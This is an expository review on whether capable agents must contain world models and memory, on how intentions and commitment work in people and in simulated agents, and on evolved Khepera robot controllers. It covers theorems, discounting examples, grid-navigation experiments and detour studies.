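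A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must change at the same place, since 35% is less than nine tenths of 65%. With $\delta = 0.5$, either button is good enough at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. For the general case, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push counts as two basic goals and the button counts as one. With $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.15. With a thousand pushes, this limit falls to 0.015. Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would then reveal $p$ to within 0.05. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opened on only one push in a thousand, the error limit for the thousand-push goal at $\delta = 0.1$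 would be about as large as the probability itself, so the robot could treat the door as permanently shut.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

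The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, which they must attain right after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, gives no informative limits on the transition probabilities. To open a door at the next step, a robot only has to know that pushing works more often than pulling. It will push whether the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.2.

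### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem covers only fully observed worlds, and they leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. They also note that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

Suppose an engineer works out the better button for every door and every $k$ and stores the answers in a table. One robot looks up its action in this table, while another calculates the odds each time it receives a goal. If both press the same buttons, the investigator recovers the same probabilities from both, even though the first relies on compiled anticipation and the second anticipates at run time. The investigator cannot use the theorem to tell them apart because it concerns only which action follows which history and goal. That would require looking inside the robots,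 as researchers have done with networks that represent future moves.

This affects how to read the conclusion of Richens and colleagues that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They contrast it with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that agents can behave intelligently without internal representations. For agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, the theorem contradicts Brooks's view if it is a claim about the information in a policy, but the view may still be true if it is about what agents compute while acting.

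### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided $\delta$ is below 0.5. Without this condition, a robot could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin. It would succeed half the time whatever the door did, and so at least half as often as the best possible robot, but its choices would carry no information about $p$. When $\delta$ is below 0.5, the robot has to favour the better button whenever one outcome is much more likely. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for deterministic agents. For a thousand pushes with $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.020 instead of 0.015.

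Cifuentes extends the result to partially observed worlds, even those in which every state looks the same. An agent in such a world never knows where it is, but it still has to know how the world works, because its goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as the goal requires, and it may succeed without detecting it. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and for that it has to know how likely the door is to open.

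Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal. The result also fails for some goals that refer to observations instead of hidden states. If all states look the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from the policy. The extension therefore doesn't show that every competent agent with a limited view must model what it cannot see.

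Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must master. The ten-push goal consists of 1,024 sequences of openings and failures, divided between the two buttons, but Cifuentes needs only goals with two sequences each. For example, the robot might have to press A and have the door open at the next push, or press B and have it stay shut for $s$ pushes in a row. The door opens with probability 0.3, stays shut three times in a row with probability 0.343, and four times with probability 0.240. An optimal robot therefore presses B when $s = 3$ and A when $s = 4$. Those two choices alone are enough to place $p$ between 0.276 and 0.318.

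### Memory that merges different futures

Under partial observability, what an agent can predict depends on what it remembers. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects memory and prediction by having the agent bet on whether a given outcome will follow if it takes a given series of actions. The agent's regret is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. Nayebi requires regret to be low only on average, over a specified mixture of histories and bets.

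A less reliable version of the green and red light from the earlier waiting example illustrates the argument. Suppose the later reward arrives with probability 0.9 after green and 0.1 after red, and the light is off by the time the agent bets. An agent whose memory is the same after both colours must bet the same way after both, or randomise in the same way, so it wins half its bets over the two cases. An agent that remembers the colour can win 90%. The forgetful agent's regret is therefore $1 - 0.5/0.9 \approx 0.44$.

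In the general theorem, Nayebi considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. For some of these pairs, the agent's memory is the same after both histories, but a bet has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other. (Here $\gamma$ is a margin of confidence, not the discount factor.) If a fraction $q$ of all the combinations of pair and bet are of this kind, then

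$$\text{average regret} \ge q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, the average regret is at least 0.044. An agent with less regret cannot be merging that many histories with different futures. It may still forget anything that doesn't affect the bets, such as which of two shades of green it saw, if the same reward follows both.

The bets give less information than the buttons did, because an optimal agent makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi shows that one therefore cannot, in general, recover the probabilities from such bets. To recover them, one can let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. With ten evenly spaced chances, the typical error (root mean square) is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01.

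In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that aren't told which of several worlds they are in. They assume that in two of these worlds, every nearly optimal policy is likely to pass through a certain state, and that the good actions there are different in each world and better than all others by some minimum amount. They prove that if an agent is nearly optimal in both worlds, the probability distribution of its memory when it reaches that state must differ between them. For example, suppose the agent always reaches the state by step 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and a wrong action there reduces the return by at least 0.5. The result then applies to any agent whose expected return is within about 0.23 of the optimum in both worlds.

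This shows that the memory has to distinguish the worlds, though perhaps only by a label. Yamin and colleagues also reach a stronger conclusion, that one can decode from memory what each action would do next. To get there, they further assume that the memory is sufficient to estimate the values of a set of goals that test one-step predictions. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because a memory from which one can answer enough questions about the next step already contains a model of it.

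They illustrate both results with a corridor that ends in a fork. In half the episodes, the up and down controls are swapped without a signal. A memoryless network reached the correct end in 19% of episodes. Recurrent networks did so in 75% to 78%, and a network that was given its last three steps did so in 88%. A memoryless network that was told which controls applied always succeeded. Always making the same choice at the fork would have succeeded in 50% of episodes, so the memoryless network's 19% partly reflects poor training.

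The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor revealed the swap. After the agent had entered one arm and come back, the classifier was right 97% to 100% of the time for networks with memory, but still only 50% of the time for the memoryless network.

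### What success at one task reveals

All these theorems concern agents that do well across many goals, bets or worlds, but a waiting test usually involves only one choice. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after three steps, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the larger reward arrives only with probability $p$. Waiting is worth $2.187p$, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is above 0.46. An agent that always waits is optimal at both $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, so its patience is very little evidence of what it knows about the future.

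An observer can learn more by varying the size of the later reward. If an agent waits exactly when waiting is worth more, it starts to wait at a size of $1/(0.729p)$, so if it starts at about 1.71, $p$ is 0.8. But the agent only needs to store the number 1.71 and compare it with the reward on offer. An observer who knows the discount factor can work out $p$ from that number, even though the agent never calculates a probability or represents the wait.

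Detours are similar. In a maze with fixed walls, an agent with a single target needs only one stored direction for each square. These directions show that certain moves are possible but don't reveal where many of the walls are. If an agent can take the shortest route between any two squares, its routes reveal every wall, because it steps straight to a neighbouring square unless a wall is in the way.

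The goals in the proofs are also unlike most practical tasks. Choosing between "at most three openings" and "more than three" is close to answering a question about probability, so an agent naturally needs the probability to choose well. A robot might be good at fetching, charging and avoiding obstacles without ever facing such a choice, and the theorems would then not apply to it. Failure at such goals also doesn't show that an agent lacks a model, since, as Richens and colleagues note, it may have learned an accurate one and still plan badly.

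## Philosophical arguments and simulations about keeping to an intention

The patient agents described so far wait because they rate waiting highest whenever they compare their options. People, however, tend to say that they decide on a long project once, and that the decision then seems to keep them going when something else looks better. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether a stored decision has this effect.

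*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, describes two positions. On the proximal view, every decision is about what to do right now. Someone who spends half a day assembling furniture makes a long series of such decisions, which add up to one project because the person's values and options stay much the same. The philosopher Chandra Sripada defends a proximal view in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). On the distal view, people can also decide now what to do later. The resulting intention persists, and they don't re-evaluate it each time they could act differently.

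The distal view comes from Bratman (1987), who treats intentions as parts of incomplete plans. If you intend to fly to Paris in July, you have settled where to go but not which flight to book, and you stop considering anything that would keep you at home. You can't sensibly intend two incompatible things, though you can want both. Richard Holton applies a similar idea to willpower in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms to resist desires they expect to have later, and which works only if they don't reconsider it when those desires arrive.

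On the proximal view, the agent uses remembered information, such as general facts (semantic memory) and particular past events (episodic memory), to work out the likely results of each option. On the distal view, memory must also preserve the decision itself and protect it from passing changes in motivation.

### A task due by Friday

The abstract compares the two views using an unpleasant task that an agent has to do by Friday. From Monday to Thursday, the agent can always put it off, but the longer it does so, the greater the risk that something unforeseen will get in the way. People are able to plan such a task for early in the week and then do it. The abstract considers three ways in which reinforcement learning might explain this without a stored intention:

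1. Actions reveal preferences. If someone does the task on Monday, it was not really costly compared with the alternatives.
2. The agent calculates that the growing risk makes delay too expensive, perhaps with the help of a higher-level policy that controls how it makes decisions.
3. The agent simulates doing the task early and builds a successor representation, which records how often it can expect to be in each later situation, counting later visits for less. This might allow it to treat the whole sequence of actions as a single unit.

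The abstract rejects all three because they include only decisions about the present and only memory that supplies information. The first does seem to remove the problem by definition, since it cannot distinguish a person who doesn't mind the task from one who dreads it and does it anyway. The third is weak because an agent gets values from a successor representation by multiplying the expected visits by the current rewards. If putting the task off becomes more attractive on Monday morning, the new values will favour doing so.

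The second explanation is harder to dismiss. Suppose finishing in time is worth 10 to an agent all week. The effort counts as 4 on the day itself but only 2 when it is at least a day away, and each postponement carries a 10% risk that the task will never get done. On Sunday, the agent prefers Monday, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8, to Tuesday, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. But on Monday, doing the task now is worth only 10 − 4 = 6, while waiting until Tuesday is worth 7.2, so the agent postpones. It does the same each day until Friday, when there is only a 66% chance that it can still do the task.

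If the effort counted as 4 today and 3.96 tomorrow, the agent would do the task on Monday, because waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 6.04 ≈ 5.4. The growing risk is therefore enough to explain why an agent with nearly stable preferences acts early.

An agent whose preferences do shift can also act early if it predicts its own later choices. It predicts that it would put the task off on both Wednesday and Thursday, so putting it off on Tuesday would delay it until Friday. On Tuesday, the agent values waiting until Friday at only $0.9^3 \times 8 \approx 5.8$ and doing the task immediately at 6, so it does the task that day. On Monday, it foresees this and puts the task off by one day.

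| How the agent decides | Day it does the task | Chance that it gets done |
|---|---|---|
| Compares afresh each day, expecting to do the task tomorrow | Friday | 66% |
| Compares afresh each day, predicting its later choices | Tuesday | 90% |
| Keeps to Sunday's decision | Monday | 100% |
| Has nearly stable preferences and compares afresh | Monday | 100% |

This is probably the proximal side's best reply. The agent acted on Tuesday, still early in the week, without storing an intention. Anticipation achieved much of what the distal view attributes to memory. The reply has limits, because the agent must accurately predict its own future weakness and still runs a 10% risk that it would have rejected on Sunday. Even so, early action alone doesn't show that someone is keeping to an earlier decision.

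*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges the distal view more directly. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts planning about how to do it. In reinforcement learning, planning means simulating actions in a model of the environment and calculating where they lead, so an agent evaluates the means while it is still choosing the end. In experiments with two-stage choices, people's first choice reflects both what the second stage offers and how likely they are to reach it. This is good evidence that people look ahead when they choose, but it doesn't show what happens after they have chosen. An agent could select ends and means together, store the result, and then refuse to run the simulation again.

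### When preferences reverse

Keeping to a decision matters most when the agent's preferences later change. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$, which divides each reward by 1 plus its delay, must choose between 4 units after a delay of 5 and 10 units after a delay of 8. At the start, the larger reward is worth 10/9 ≈ 1.11 and the smaller 4/6 ≈ 0.67. When the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth its full 4, while the larger is still 3 time units away and worth only 10/4 = 2.5, so the agent now prefers the smaller one.

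| Time passed | 4 units, hyperbolic | 10 units, hyperbolic | 4 units, exponential ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 10 units, exponential ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.36 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.24 | 5.90 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 7.29 |

The hyperbolic agent prefers the larger reward for the first four time units and the smaller one after that, although the rewards haven't changed and the agent has learned nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes to pay in, prefers one more small indulgence first.

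The exponential agent never switches, because waiting raises the value of both rewards in the same proportion. With $\gamma$ below about 0.74, it would prefer the 4 units from the beginning. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, credit the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Strotz with showing that exponential discounting makes choices consistent over time. Such an agent has no temptation to resist, so a stored resolution would not improve its choices.

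Story and colleagues also give a reason why a sensible agent might discount hyperbolically. If a promised reward has a constant, known chance of disappearing at each moment, its expected value falls exponentially with delay. If the agent doesn't know that chance, it should average over the possible values, and the average of many exponential curves is roughly hyperbolic. With a suitable distribution of possible values, the average is exactly the formula used above.

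But an agent that discounts for this reason should not change its mind. An offer that has already lasted five time units is probably fairly safe, so the agent should now multiply the value of the larger reward by 6/9 instead of 1/4. The 10 units are then worth 6.67, more than the 4 on offer. The reversal occurs only if the agent forgets how long it has waited or ignores what the wait has revealed. This agent has to remember a piece of evidence, which the proximal view allows, rather than a decision.

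Temptation can also arise without discounting. The philosopher Natalie Gold considers cases where someone's judgement about what is best shifts temporarily when the time to act comes. Even someone with stable preferences can end up with a bad result by choosing one step at a time, as in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000.

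If he decides beforehand to stop at setting 50 and does, he earns $500,000 and probably feels little. If he asks each week whether one more step is worth it, he ends in agony. This is a problem for the claim that stable values are enough to keep someone committed to a long project. It is less of a problem for reinforcement learning, where an agent ranks situations by a single number and so can't prefer every setting to the one before it and also prefer the first to the last.

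### Removing an option or keeping a resolution

An agent whose preferences reverse over time can protect its original choice by precommitment, making the tempting option unavailable or attaching a penalty to it in advance. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the example with 4 and 10 units, the agent would initially give up as much as 0.44 in present value to have the smaller reward removed. Five time units later, it would prefer the 4 units but could no longer have them.

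Once the option is gone, the agent doesn't need to remember its decision, because the decision has changed its surroundings. But it does need foresight when it removes the option, since an agent that expects to go on preferring the 10 units has no reason to give up anything for a lock. That foresight may be built into a learned habit, for example if training has taught the agent to lock the smaller reward away whenever it gets the chance.

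A resolution leaves the tempting option available, so the agent has to retain something from the past. In the simplest version, it stores one bit, "wait for the 10", and follows a rule to act on it without comparing the rewards again. Without that bit, an agent in the same position would take the 4. A resolution might instead work by adding a penalty for breaking it. At the moment of temptation, the agent values the 4 units above the 10 by 1.5, so the penalty would have to be greater than 1.5. The agent would then compare its options as the proximal view requires, but the comparison would include a trace of the earlier decision.

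These two versions differ as the temptation grows, because a large enough immediate reward will outweigh any fixed penalty but won't affect an agent that never makes the comparison. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) argues for something closer to the second version. In its account, a standing intention filters out options inconsistent with it before the agent calculates their value, which a mechanism based only on value can't do because the agent might value an excluded option highly. The abstract combines this filter with Sripada's model, in which values guide the choice among the remaining options.

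*Beyond Deliberation* also questions whether a stored intention stays the same. While a person rests, replay of past experiences may change how valuable the goal seems, and memories lose detail over time. Someone who set out to get a particular job may later remember only that she wanted a certain kind of career. A similar job elsewhere, which her intention once ruled out, then becomes acceptable although she never reconsidered. On this account, she deliberates again only when the accumulated changes are large enough to justify the effort. The proposal is based on memory research, and the abstract reports no test of it. If it is right, people's stored intentions are less like a fixed bit than the simple model suggests.

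### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman gives another reason for keeping to plans, unrelated to temptation. Thinking takes time, and an agent that reconsiders everything at every step may never get much done. The agent may therefore do better with a habit of not revisiting its decisions, even if it sometimes carries out a plan that it would have dropped after another look. Whether this habit helps depends on how often the world changes and how long thinking takes, and researchers can vary both in a simulation.

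Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and a changing, unpredictable grid for it to act in. They expected the best way of managing deliberation to depend largely on the environment. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld in which the agent scored by reaching holes in the grid before they vanished. They measured effectiveness as the share of available points the agent collected, and they varied how fast the world changed and how much of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering it. A bold agent completed the whole plan first, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity.

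When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better, because cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had vanished and could turn to a new one, while bold agents kept walking towards holes that were gone.

In an example with invented numbers, a hole is ten steps away. The cautious agent plans ten times on the way and the bold agent once, so if each round of planning takes as long as $c$ steps, the cautious agent spends an extra $9c$ steps' time on planning. With probability $q$, the hole vanishes halfway, and the bold agent then wastes five steps. Caution saves time on average when $5q > 9c$. This requires the hole to vanish on more than 18% of trips if planning takes a tenth of a step, and is impossible if planning takes a whole step.

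An agent could also make a check that takes little computation, such as whether the hole is still there, and plan again only if the check fails. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* develops this idea for belief-desire-intention systems, a type of artificial agent based partly on Bratman's theory. It proposes that an agent should reopen a decision when an option that conflicts with it is valuable enough on a dimension the agent can assess with almost no computation. In the grid, a new hole right beside the agent might qualify, since the agent can notice it without planning.

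Boldness helps in these simulations only because it saves computation. A point is worth the same to the agent throughout, so it is never tempted to abandon a plan that it would still endorse on reflection. If planning were accurate and took no time or computation, replanning at every step could never make the agent worse off. A faster computer could make the hyperbolic agent worse off, because the agent would compare the 4 and 10 units more often, including at the moment when the comparison goes wrong.

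Reviewing a choice only at fixed times can both save computation and guard against later preferences. If the hyperbolic agent reviews its choice only at times 0, 3 and 6, and the 4 units are available only at time 5, it will never consider taking them. An experimenter can test which purpose an agent's commitment serves by reducing the computation needed to reconsider. An agent that is only saving computation should then become more flexible, while one that is guarding against its own later preferences has no reason to.

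Replanning can harm an agent whose estimates are noisy, even when planning uses no resources and nothing tempts the agent. If two goals are equally good, noise may make first one and then the other look slightly better, so the agent goes back and forth between them. Researchers have reported a chess network that fails to settle on one winning plan, and language models that don't settle on a hidden word they have supposedly chosen.

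### People compared with agents that recompute

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people commit themselves when a task gives them little reason to. Participants steered a hungry figure across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two restaurants, using as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment. The researchers ran the same tasks with an artificial agent that solved each map as a Markov decision process and chose the best action from its current position, with a little random noise. Its position was the full state, so it didn't need to remember where it had been heading.

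In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds, each starting at equal distances from the two restaurants. They knew that a random drift would sometimes push the figure off course. In the last round, the program instead pushed the figure the opposite way as soon as a participant moved it towards one restaurant and away from the other. If the two restaurants had been equally far away until then, the chosen one was now two steps farther away than the other. Even so, 35 of the 50 (70%) went to the restaurant they had first headed for. The artificial agent did so in none of its 50 runs.

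In earlier rounds, a random drift sometimes left the two restaurants equally far away. People then returned to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the artificial agent did so in 26 of 52. A later experiment used barriers to create the same situation on purpose. In that experiment, 19 of 20 people kept to their first choice, and the agent did so in 11 of 20 runs.

Something other than commitment could explain these equal-distance results. For instance, someone who slightly prefers going right will choose the restaurant on the right again even if they don't remember choosing it before. The last round of the first experiment is better evidence of commitment, because such a preference would have to outweigh two extra steps in a task where participants were supposed to save steps.

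Cheng and colleagues also found that people kept to their first choice more often when they revealed it later in the round. They take this to mean that longer deliberation produces stronger commitment. But part of the effect may arise because a late choice leaves fewer steps in which another drift could make someone switch.

The second experiment looked for a mild form of precommitment. At a crossroads, participants could take a path that led to only one restaurant or an equally short path that kept both within reach. The artificial agent had no preference, but people's choices depended on how far they had already come. The 20 participants took the path to a single restaurant about 86% of the time when the crossroads was four steps from the start, and about 80% of the time when it was six steps away. When it was at the start or one step away, their choices didn't differ clearly from chance.

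An online replication found a smaller effect, 64% after four steps. When people faced the crossroads immediately, they chose the single-restaurant path only 34% of the time, so they seemed to prefer keeping their options open. Another group saw the same barriers with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths led to both restaurants. This group showed no such preference, which makes it unlikely that people just liked the look of one path.

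In the third experiment, 20 participants collected dots, with two on the screen at any time. When they reached one, it vanished and a new one appeared elsewhere. When the old and new dots were equally far away, people chose the old one about 57% of the time, according to the researchers' statistical model. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for the new one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people had already planned to go there next. They could also have started sooner because they already knew where the old dot was but had to find the new one.

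In this experiment, people chose the old dot in 17% of trials when it was five steps farther away than the new one, but they chose the new dot in only 4% when it was five steps farther. According to the fitted model, the preference for the old dot offset less than one step of extra distance. People's choices also changed gradually with distance. This fits a decision that gives the old dot extra weight better than a filter that excludes all alternatives, although a filter that sometimes fails could produce similar averages.

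Saving computation explains part of these results. A person who has planned one route avoids working out another, and a path to a single restaurant leaves less to think about. Cheng and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since replanning on an empty grid takes hardly any effort. They cite a study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz in which participants only had to choose which of two cartoon kittens to help. Adults and children aged four to six tended to stay with their first choice even after it became the more demanding one. Saving computation also doesn't explain why people at an immediate crossroads preferred the path that left them more to think about.

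Resisting temptation doesn't explain the results either, because the restaurants were equally desirable and neither became more attractive just because it was close. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment makes people's actions easier to predict, which helps them cooperate, and that the habit persists when they are alone. In their data, a program that inferred destinations from movements identified people's goals sooner than the artificial agent's. They also report that participants in a follow-up kept to their first choice more strongly when someone was watching. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea further in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* by placing participants in different social situations.

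The comparison counts against the simplest proximal account, on which people choose whatever minimises the remaining steps from where they are. It doesn't rule out an account in which switching goals is itself a drawback, or in which people value being predictable. But an agent that takes the drawback of switching into account must know which goal it was pursuing before. In this task, the figure's position after the drift didn't reveal the earlier goal, so participants had to remember it.

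## Experiments with evolved robots

Researchers can build one robot controller with memory and another without it, then let each develop its own way of doing a task. Cheng and colleagues could not make this comparison in people, because they could not remove people's memory of where they had been heading. Since the 1990s, researchers have often developed such controllers by artificial evolution, which imitates natural selection.

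### How a controller evolves

Many of these experiments use the Khepera, a round robot about 55 mm across. It has two wheels with separate motors and eight infrared sensors that detect objects up to about one body length away. A small neural network converts the sensor readings into wheel speeds. The strengths of its connections, called weights, determine how the robot moves. Researchers usually fix the layout of the network and let only the weights evolve:

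1. A computer creates a population of networks with random weights.
2. Each network controls a robot, often a simulated one, and gets a score for how well the robot does.
3. The computer copies the networks with the best scores and makes small random changes to the weights of the copies, which form the next generation.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, often for thousands of generations.

Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, used populations of 200 networks and at least 10,000 generations, which makes two million evaluations or more. To evolve robots that drive along corridors, they gave each robot this score at every time step:

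$$f = v_l + v_r - |v_l - v_r|$$

Here $v_l$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the left and right wheels, where 1 is full speed forward, 0.5 is stationary and 0 is full speed backward. A robot scores 2 points per step for driving straight ahead at full speed, 1 for standing still and 0 for spinning on the spot. The formula has no term for avoiding walls, but a robot that crashes early collects fewer points.

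The weights stay fixed during a run, so a network without feedback connections has no memory. Any foresight it shows comes from weights that evolved over earlier generations.

Researchers can test what memory contributes by evolving two populations with the same body, task and scoring, and giving memory units to only one of them. These units feed some of the network's earlier activity back into it. Unlike a network that loses its memory after training, the networks in the other population have just as many generations to evolve ways to manage without it. However, memory units also add connections, and a larger network might do better for that reason alone. A fairer control would have the same number of extra units but no feedback.

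Evolution also leaves more of the solution open than hand design does. An engineer who builds a robot to make detours will probably include a map or a rule for following walls, whereas an evolved network may use neither. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) see this as a reason to study minimal models of cognition with evolved robots, since it reduces or at least controls the researchers' preconceptions.

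### Two detour studies

Miglino, Denaro and colleagues (1998), in *Detour Behavior in Evolving Robots*, evolved simulated Khepera robots on a task in which the robot had to go round an obstacle and could lose sight of its target on the way. Networks with memory units did better than those without. Miglino and colleagues argued that the memory units need not represent the target's position, although the result seems to support the common view that an animal making such a detour keeps that position in mind. They proposed that the units supplied an internal input that changed over time, so the network could produce suitable movements even without external input.

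A year later, Walker and Miglino (1999), in *Replicating experiments in "detour behavior" with evolved robots*, used robots to reproduce a detour experiment originally done with chicks. They calibrated their simulation with data from a physical robot and used an architecture that excluded internal representation. The robots matched the chicks' performance, and Walker and Miglino concluded that primitive detours don't require internal representations.

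These results are compatible, because Miglino and colleagues showed that memory helps, not that it is necessary. They also compared one type of network with another, while Walker and Miglino compared robots with chicks. For example, if chicks and robots without memory both succeeded in 75% of trials, and robots with memory succeeded in 90%, memory would improve performance even though robots without it matched the chicks.

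Walker and Miglino also used a broader selection criterion, rewarding exploration as well as detours. A robot that tends to move around will sometimes pass the end of a barrier without aiming for it, and selection can then build on that. Walker and Miglino suggest that detours evolve naturally out of simpler behaviour. But because the two studies differed in both tasks and selection, comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory.

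Miglino and colleagues claim that memory units can help without representing anything. If so, a robot might have an internal state but no map or stored target position. The match with chicks is therefore evidence against the need for a map or a stored position, but not necessarily against the need for some kind of internal state.

Ponticorvo, Walker and Miglino (2007), in *Evolutionary Robotics as a Tool to Investigate Spatial Cognition*, later reported that robots whose controllers rule out cognitive maps can accurately reproduce how animals behave in classic laboratory set-ups. They suggest that coordinating movement with sensation may be enough for complex spatial behaviour. As with the chicks, a match in scores alone doesn't show how the animals do it, and it would be stronger evidence if the robots also made the same kinds of errors.

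### The difference between an internal signal and a representation

When a robot's sensors detect nothing, a memoryless network receives the same input at every step and so sets the same wheel speeds. The robot can drive straight or in a circle, but it can't switch from one to the other. A circle may be enough to take it round the end of a barrier until it sees the target again. For example, if the wheels are 5 cm apart and one turns at five thirds the speed of the other, the robot follows a circle with a radius of 10 cm. A much longer barrier would require a different circle.

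A single memory unit gives the robot more options. Suppose the unit's activity is 1 when the target disappears and falls by 20% at each step, and the robot drives straight until the activity drops below 0.3, then turns right. The activity is 0.33 after five steps and 0.26 after six, so the robot starts turning after six steps. The unit acts as a timer that may help the robot reach the target, but its activity is the same whether the target is 20 cm or 40 cm away.

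The timer is an internal signal, which is activity inside the controller that affects what the robot does. To represent the target's position, a signal must also vary with that position, and the robot must use this variation to steer. An experimenter can test for this by moving the target just before it goes out of sight. If the signal represents the position, it will change and the robot will head for the new place, whereas a robot with only a timer will turn after six steps as before. The experimenter can also set the signal to the value it would have for a target somewhere else and see whether the robot goes there.

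A correlation between the signal and the target's position in one layout isn't enough to show that the signal represents that position. If the target is always to the right by the time the activity drops below 0.3, an observer can work out its direction from activity that only tracks elapsed time. Under an equally loose standard, a valve fixed open counted as a model of a whole plant.

Some signals fall in between. A unit might start at 1 if the target disappeared on the right and at −1 if it disappeared on the left, then fade towards zero. It would carry one bit about the target, plus the time since the robot last saw it. Whether this counts as a representation is partly a matter of definition, but it is clearly less than a stored position. Miglino and colleagues' claim that the memory units *need not* represent the target is compatible with such cases. It means that a simpler explanation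 is sufficient, but does not show that the units held no information about the target.

A simple internal state can also keep a robot pursuing a goal. Ziemke and colleagues describe a toy-car robot, built by Lisa Meeden and others, that alternated between approaching a light and avoiding it. Feedback in its network let it keep to its current strategy while it dealt with obstacles. Meeden's group called this behaviour "plan-like", although the robot never explicitly anticipated future situations.

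Evolution can also produce something closer to a map. In the mid-1990s, Floreano and Mondada evolved a recurrent network on a physical robot. Over generations, the robot learned to find a battery charger and return to it periodically. They report that the network developed an internal map of the area without anyone designing it, and that the robot chose its path according to its location and remaining energy. A signal that varies with the robot's location and guides its route is much closer to meeting the conditions for representation than a timer is. Later researchers used tasks that demand more memory. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) describes evolved recurrent networks controlling a simulated robot in a triple T-maze, a test of spatial and working memory in rats.

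### Robots that drove on their own predictions

Ziemke and colleagues asked whether a robot could act on predicted sensor readings instead of real ones. They started from Hesslow's simulation hypothesis, that thinking ahead is perception and action carried on internally. On this view, the brain prepares a movement without making it, predicts what it would then sense, and responds to the prediction as it would to a real sensation. A chain of such steps could stand in for the outside world. People can do something similar. In an experiment by Lee and Thompson, people looked around a room, then walked to marked places and avoided obstacles almost as accurately with their eyes closed as with them open.

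In their early experiments, Ziemke and colleagues selected recurrent networks both for driving well and for accurately predicting the next readings of the eight proximity sensors. They then replaced the real readings with the network's predictions for ten steps at a time. In a typical run, the robot twice failed to start a turn in time and once turned the wrong way. The network mostly predicted that the front sensors' readings would stay the same, which was usually right because these sensors had a short range and were rarely active. If the readings changed on 2% of steps, for example, a network that always predicted no change would be right 98% of the time but wrong just when the robot had to turn.

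The researchers then changed the sensor, the network and the scoring. The new sensor had a range of about 30 cm and detected a rod at the end of each of four equally long corridors, but not the walls. The network now had two feed-forward modules:

- The driving module set the wheel speeds from ten sensor values.
- The prediction module took the sensor values and wheel speeds and produced ten values to replace the next sensor reading.

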